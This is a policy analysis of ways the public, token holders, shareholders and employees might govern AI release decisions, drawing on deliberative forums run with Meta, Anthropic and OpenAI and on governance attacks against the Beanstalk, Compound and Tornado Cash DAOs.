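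Meta, Facebook's parent company, uses a kind of assembly called Deliberative Polling, which researchers at Stanford University direct. In October 2023 it held a Community Forum on generative AI, described in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video in small groups and put questions to experts. They considered 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as whether chatbots should seem human, remember past conversations, or take part in romantic relationships. A control group of 1,108 people answered the same surveys without joining the discussions.

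*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that opinions shifted by up to 20.5% on some questions. By the end of the forum, most participants accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users know they are talking to an AI. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 66% to 75% in Spain and from 50% to 54% in the United States.

The participants were not a perfect sample. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, and about 9% of them attended the forum. Weighting the results by age, gender and education cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI. Nearly 60% of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, whereas seven months earlier only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, according to a survey cited in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024).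 The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members had also said they were interested in taking part. The bias may be small, since chatbot users and non-users mostly had similar views, but non-users tended to be more cautious.

Meta did not promise to follow the results. Broxmeyer, a governance director at the company, wrote that they would "complement" advice from experts and others. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, says the forum influenced its plans for chatbot memory, its notices to users, and its choice of a more neutral default style for AI agents. Outsiders can't tell which of these choices Meta would have made anyway. Participants also approved of features that a chatbot company would probably want, such as memory and a humanlike manner, as long as users knew about them. Meta's commitment would be better tested if participants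 rejected a profitable feature.

### Asking the public to write a model's rules

Also in 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable suggestions, which left 275 statements.

To choose among the statements, software sorted the participants into two groups with different opinions and multiplied each statement's approval in one group by its approval in the other. A statement with 90% and 85% approval scores 0.77, while one with 100% and 60% scores 0.60. The cut-off was about 0.72, so the larger group could not impose rules that the smaller one disliked.

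The resulting "constitution" shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic was using, but emphasized objectivity and access for people with disabilities more. Anthropic then trained two otherwise identical models, one on each constitution. They did about equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The experiment compared only one pair of models, but it suggests that a company can use rules written by the public without making its model less capable.

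This was closer to a survey than an assembly, because the participants heard no experts and did not discuss the statements with each other. Huang and colleagues also had to make many decisions for the participants. For instance, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do this. They left open how to balance conflicting rules, which is the main difficulty in a release decision.

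Anthropic had not committed to using the public's version. The company's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five individuals, "several Claude models" and "many other contributors" as its authors. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri complains that the document neither mentions the experiment nor adopts any of its lessons.

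OpenAI has gone further in changing its rules, although it too decided which changes to accept. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's Model Spec. Where they disagreed, staff and AI models drafted possible changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest, partly because of risks that the participants could not have seen in the examples, such as mass political manipulation. It didn't ask the participants whether the final changes reflected what they had meant.

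### The forums of 2025 and 2026

More recent forums have covered broader subjects but have been no more binding. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how AI agents should act on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as the participating companies, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Participants were happy to let agents do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones without safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before a final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the exercise a possible "blueprint", but mentions no commitment to follow the results and no product that had changed because of them by March 2026. The organisers planned another forum with more companies for later in 2026.

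Another forum that month asked 550 people in the same two countries about AI wearables, such as smart glasses, including who should decide the rules for them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the results in June. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a third exercise, which concerned legislation rather than a company's products. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The law does not deal with generative AI.

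### Has the public ever decided on a release?

The public appears never to have been asked, through an assembly or a vote, whether a specific frontier model should be released. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, officials made the decision. Meta's criteria for its forums exclude such questions, because a topic must affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". There is therefore no record from which to estimate how accurate the public would be.

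The existing forums would also be too slow. Stanford published the results of the 2023 forum about five months after it took place, and those of the wearables forum after about seven. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A company could get an answer much faster by keeping a trained panel on call, and it could act without waiting for a polished report. Facebook's last vote took about three weeks from proposal to result, but most of its voters had probably not studied the documents.

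### The claim of those who bear the risk

The best argument for asking the public is still that people who bear a risk should consent to it. Abiri distinguishes transparency from legitimacy. A company that publishes its rules shows people how it has decided, but that doesn't mean they have authorized it to decide.

A vote among a model's users would be a poor way to get that authority, because many of the people at risk would not be users. An assembly drawn from the whole population would include them.

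Confidential evidence is a serious obstacle. To judge whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough, an assembly would have needed details of the technique for bypassing them, which hundreds of people could hardly have kept secret. A few members could get security clearance, but they couldn't then explain their decision to the others. OpenAI's reason for rejecting some of the public's suggestions shows a milder form of this problem, since people can't weigh risks they haven't been told about.

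An assembly could avoid much of this problem by setting only the limit, before the model exists, and leaving the rest to experts, much like the US nuclear consultation of 1983. It might decide that a release may add no more than 0.02 percentage points to the annual risk of a major epidemic. Members would not need secret information to set that limit, but their answer may depend on how the organisers phrase the question. If such an epidemic would kill 1.4 million people on average, the same limit could be described as an added one-in-5,000 chance of an epidemic each year or as 280 expected deaths a year. Many people would probably find the one-in-5,000 chance easier to accept. Engelmann and colleagues recommend that several independent parties present competing accounts of an issue. The organisers could also give each description to half of the groups. If the two halves chose very different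 limits, neither answer would be a sound basis for a decision.

Deciding whom to include is harder. People in dozens of countries use the leading models, and an engineered epidemic could reach all of them, but they share no electorate. National opinions also differ widely. After the 2023 forum, 82% of Brazilian participants thought AI had a positive impact, compared with 54% of Americans. Chang and colleagues treated the four countries as separate deliberations and did not have to reconcile their views, but anyone making a release decision would have to. A worldwide assembly of 1,000 people chosen in proportion to population would include only about 40 Americans, although the US government has the most legal power over the companies. If the most cautious country's view prevailed, any country could block access for all the others, while using the average view would expose some populations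 to more risk than they had agreed to.

An assembly usually disbands after setting a limit, so someone else has to check whether the company respects the limit. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could do this, since it can already halt a release. It would then be enforcing a limit it had not chosen, and the public could see when it allowed an exception.

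## Votes weighted by ownership: attacks on crypto organisations

An assembly gives each member one vote, but in most crypto organisations votes come with tokens, which people can buy or borrow. In 2022 someone borrowed enough votes to pass a proposal that drained the funds of an organisation called Beanstalk. In 2024 a group with about 6% of the tokens in another organisation, Compound, won a vote to put $24 million into a scheme the group controlled. Neither attacker had to break the voting rules, and each organisation later turned to a small group of trusted people for protection.

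### How a token-weighted vote works

The usual name for such an organisation is a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Someone who controls enough tokens submits a proposal, including the code that will carry it out.
2. After a delay, the software records how many votes each person has. Many DAOs count only tokens that their owners have delegated, either to a representative or to themselves.
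3. Members vote, usually over several days.
4. The proposal passes if a majority favours it and enough tokens take part. This minimum is the quorum.
5. After a further waiting period, the software carries out the proposal, often automatically.

Facebook could treat its users' vote as advisory and go ahead anyway. A DAO that executes votes automatically has no manager who can do that, but it also has nobody who must check that a proposal is sensible, or even honest, before it takes effect.

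### Few tokens vote, and a few people control them

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) studied 54 DAOs in October 2026 and found that recent votes at the median DAO drew about 4.3% of all tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues had also found low turnout in early 2024, averaging 5% across 26 DAOs.

Many owners have good reasons not to vote. Strnad (2025) points out in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* that studying a proposal takes time and a small holder's vote almost never changes the result. Investors who own many different tokens can't follow every organisation.

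Delegation lets these owners hand their votes to someone who follows the proposals, but it also concentrates power. In the median DAO in Madhwal and colleagues' data, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes and the top ten controlled 98%. In 24 of the 38 DAOs for which they could calculate it, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, though other voters might still defeat the proposal. Sometimes the people who run the project also hold most of the votes. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, which found that insiders in 7.54% of them had, on average, enough votes to decide alone.

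This concentration removes much of the benefit of having many judges. Suppose one delegate has 42% of the votes and 58 others have 1% each, and that they vote independently and are each right 70% of the time. If all 59 had equal votes, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. With unequal votes, the result is right only about 70% of the time, because when the largest delegate is wrong, at least 51 of the other 58 must be right to outvote it.

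### Beanstalk: a majority that lasted for one transaction

Beanstalk issued a cryptocurrency, the Bean, that was meant to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited Beans or certain other assets received votes. An ordinary proposal had to go through a full voting period, but an emergency procedure let a two-thirds majority carry one out after 24 hours. Stephens explains in *Flash loan governance vulnerability* that this procedure counted whatever votes people held at that moment, even if they had acquired them seconds earlier.

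On April 16, 2022, an unknown attacker submitted two Beanstalk proposals that both seemed to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. One relied on code that the attacker had not yet published, so nobody else could check what the proposal would do. In a public meeting after the attack, Beanstalk's founders said they had found the proposals strange but "didn't think much of it".

A day later, the attacker took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower borrows and repays the money within a single blockchain transaction. In one transaction, the attacker deposited the money, gained a two-thirds majority, carried out the proposal, withdrew other people's deposits and repaid the loan. The founders put the attacker's share of the votes at 67%, while Stephens puts it at roughly 79%.

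Feichtinger and colleagues estimate the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at around $76 million. The founders say the $76 million excludes the value of the Beans.

A two-thirds majority, normally hard to reach, offers little protection when someone can borrow the votes for a few seconds. The emergency procedure also left only a day to investigate two odd proposals. An AI company that allowed a shorter review for urgent releases would create a similar weakness, because anyone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could call a release urgent.

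Beanstalk's founders had kept the power to stop the software. They used it after the theft to pause Beanstalk and remove its voting system.

### Compound: 682,191 votes to 633,636

Compound is a service for lending cryptocurrency. Holders of its token, COMP, vote on its rules and treasury. In May 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by an investor known as Humpy, asked Compound to invest some of the treasury's COMP in the group's product, goldCOMP. The group would manage the investment through a multisig, an account whose transactions need the approval of several people.

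According to *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* (alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues), a member of OpenZeppelin, Compound's paid security adviser, traced 325,000 votes to tokens that someone had withdrawn from the same exchange and delegated to new addresses. OpenZeppelin warned Compound's members early but, like the outside evaluators at AI companies, had no power to stop a proposal.

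On July 15 the group tried again and lost by 578,660 votes to 118,530, as Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) records. alextnetto.eth and colleagues suspect that the group wanted to see how many votes its opponents could gather. Nine days later it asked for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. It won by 682,191 votes to 633,636, according to The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). The group had gained more than 560,000 votes since July 15, compared with about 55,000 for its opponents. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* reports that only 57 addresses took part.

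The opponents lost by 48,555 votes. Compound was about to delegate 250,000 COMP to eight active participants, but the delegation came just under a week too late, according to a summary on Goverland, a site for following DAO votes.

Humpy objected to the word "steal" and said the contract limited what the group could do with the money. But the trading firm Wintermute, which also voted at Compound, had warned that only the group's multisig wallet could withdraw the investment, so Compound could not recover it on its own. The group could also decide who voted with the tokens deposited in goldCOMP. alextnetto.eth and colleagues calculated that the group's share of all tokens would rise from 6% to 11%, which would have made the next vote much easier to win.

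An hour after the vote, a member proposed transferring control of the treasury to a multisig run by Compound's community. The two sides then settled. Humpy cancelled the investment, and Compound agreed to distribute 30% of its reserves to people who locked up their COMP, according to Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*.

OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* describes this as the prevention of an attack, which kept $24 million safe. But Humpy's group owned a lot of COMP and could expect a share of the new payments, so Compound may have avoided a larger loss by rewarding the people who threatened it.

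### What it costs to capture a vote

Both cases exposed the same weakness. A token-weighted vote counts only the tokens used to vote, and most tokens are not used. An attacker therefore needs only enough tokens to outvote the active opponents and meet the quorum. If honest holders with 6% of all tokens vote no, the attacker needs just over 6% rather than half.

Suppose a DAO has 10 million tokens worth $48 each, which is close to Compound's situation in July 2024. Just over 6% of them would cost about $29 million, while half would cost $240 million. An attacker who bought the 6% would still own those tokens after the vote. If the attack made their price fall by 20%, the attacker would lose about $5.8 million and could profit from any theft larger than that. The price of Compound's token fell by nearly 7% in the day after the vote.

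This calculation leaves out the difficulty of buying so many tokens without driving up the price. Feichtinger and colleagues found that the treasury of one DAO, Ampleforth, held outside assets worth about five times as much as all the delegated tokens. But the largest decentralised exchange had only enough tokens available to match about 9% of the delegated votes. An attacker may find more on centralised exchanges, where the Golden Boys apparently got most of their COMP.

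In six of the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, at least one account already held more tokens than all owners together had delegated. Its owner could have gained a majority by activating those votes, without buying any tokens. Bribing delegates may also be cheaper than buying tokens, because delegates often control far more votes than they own tokens and so lose little if the price falls.

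Raising the quorum is a poor solution. Compound required 400,000 votes in favour, or 4% of all tokens. Requiring 8%, or 800,000 votes, would have stopped the July proposal, but average turnout in the first half of 2024 was 508,000 COMP, so most ordinary proposals would have failed too. Madhwal and colleagues found 11 DAOs whose quorum was higher than all the votes their members had delegated.

### Defences, and who ends up with the power

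Counting only the votes people held at an earlier date stops attacks that use flash loans. If Beanstalk had counted only votes held before the proposal, the borrowed $1 billion would have given the attacker no votes. This defence keeps power with the token holders, but it doesn't stop a patient buyer like Humpy. It can also let people vote after selling their tokens, when the result no longer affects them financially.

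A waiting period between a vote and its execution gives people time to notice a bad decision. At Compound the wait was two days, just long enough for the rescue proposal's voter list to be locked before the Golden Boys could use their new tokens. But waiting helps only if someone can cancel the decision, and it slows down repairs. In 2021 Compound's members approved a software update that gave away COMP by mistake, and the correction had to go through the same voting process. An AI company that needed a shareholder vote to withdraw a dangerous model would have the same problem.

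Other defences rely on a small group. After the theft, Beanstalk added a multisig as a human check on its software, according to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025). Compound's members gave their community multisig the power to cancel malicious proposals, and Compound Foundation (2026) proposed extending that power until February 2030. Another proposal on Goverland would let five specialist organisations set Compound's risk limits. Three of the five would have to approve each change, and token holders could veto it.

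The lending service Aave has a similar arrangement for emergencies. In November 2023 its guardian, a small body that can pause the software, quickly closed the markets put at risk by a newly found flaw, and members later voted on reopening them. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) classifies the pause as "bounded delegated authority" rather than collective governance. This division of labour seems sensible because thousands of people can't examine a security flaw in an hour, but it means members depend on the guardian's judgment when speed matters most.

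ENS, a DAO that runs a naming system for crypto addresses, has put clear limits on such a group. It found that an attack on its treasury could have returned up to three times its cost in December 2023. It therefore created a Security Council that can cancel a proposal during the two-day wait but can't make one. After two years, anyone can remove the council's power. Without this expiry date, a corrupt council could cancel every proposal, including one to abolish the council.

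An AI company could give a safety panel a similar veto. The panel could stop a release but not order one, and its power would end unless the company's owners renewed it. The expiry date is riskier for AI, however, because a company that disliked the panel could wait for its term to end. It would be better for an outside body, such as a regulator, to decide on renewal.

Voters also need to know that the proposal they approve is the one that takes effect. In 2023 an attacker persuaded members of Tornado Cash, a service for making private crypto payments, to approve a proposal that closely resembled an earlier one. A hidden function let the attacker replace the proposal's code after the vote. Approval of an AI model should apply to one exact version and its safeguards, and a significant change to either should require a new review.

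### Shareholders and employees of AI companies

Shareholders are the closest equivalent to token holders, but they normally elect directors rather than vote on products. Company law also provides some of the defences that DAOs had to build. Companies fix the list of eligible voters before the vote, and in the United States an investor who buys more than 5% of a public company's voting shares generally has to disclose the stake within days. Compound's members had to work out from blockchain records who was buying COMP.

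Some companies separate votes from ownership. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. At OpenAI, the nonprofit Foundation appoints the company's directors. Both arrangements make it hard to buy control on the stock market, but they leave the public dependent on whoever already has control.

Even with full turnout and no capture, a shareholder vote could favour too much risk, because much of the harm from a release would fall on people who own no shares. Large funds that own part of almost every company are a partial exception. If a model helped criminals attack hospitals and banks, such a fund might lose more on its other investments than it gained from the AI company. But Strnad expects this kind of investor to pay little attention to any one vote.

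Employees know more about the models and can have great influence without a formal vote. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter did not bind the board, but Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

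The letter worked because OpenAI could hardly operate without the people who signed it. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and Microsoft's offer of jobs made the signatories' threat to leave believable. Employees with fewer alternatives, or a cause that divided them, would have had much less power.

The episode is evidence of the employees' influence rather than their judgment about safety. They were choosing a leader, not deciding whether to release a model. Many also owned a stake in OpenAI, and the crisis threatened an expected chance to sell shares at a high price. Some may have signed because their colleagues had.

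A secret ballot of employees would reduce the pressure to conform, but it would not remove their financial interest. A vote to delay a model would therefore be more informative than a vote to release it. Employees who own shares may vote for release because of the money, but if most of them vote for delay, they are accepting a likely loss, and the board should find out why.
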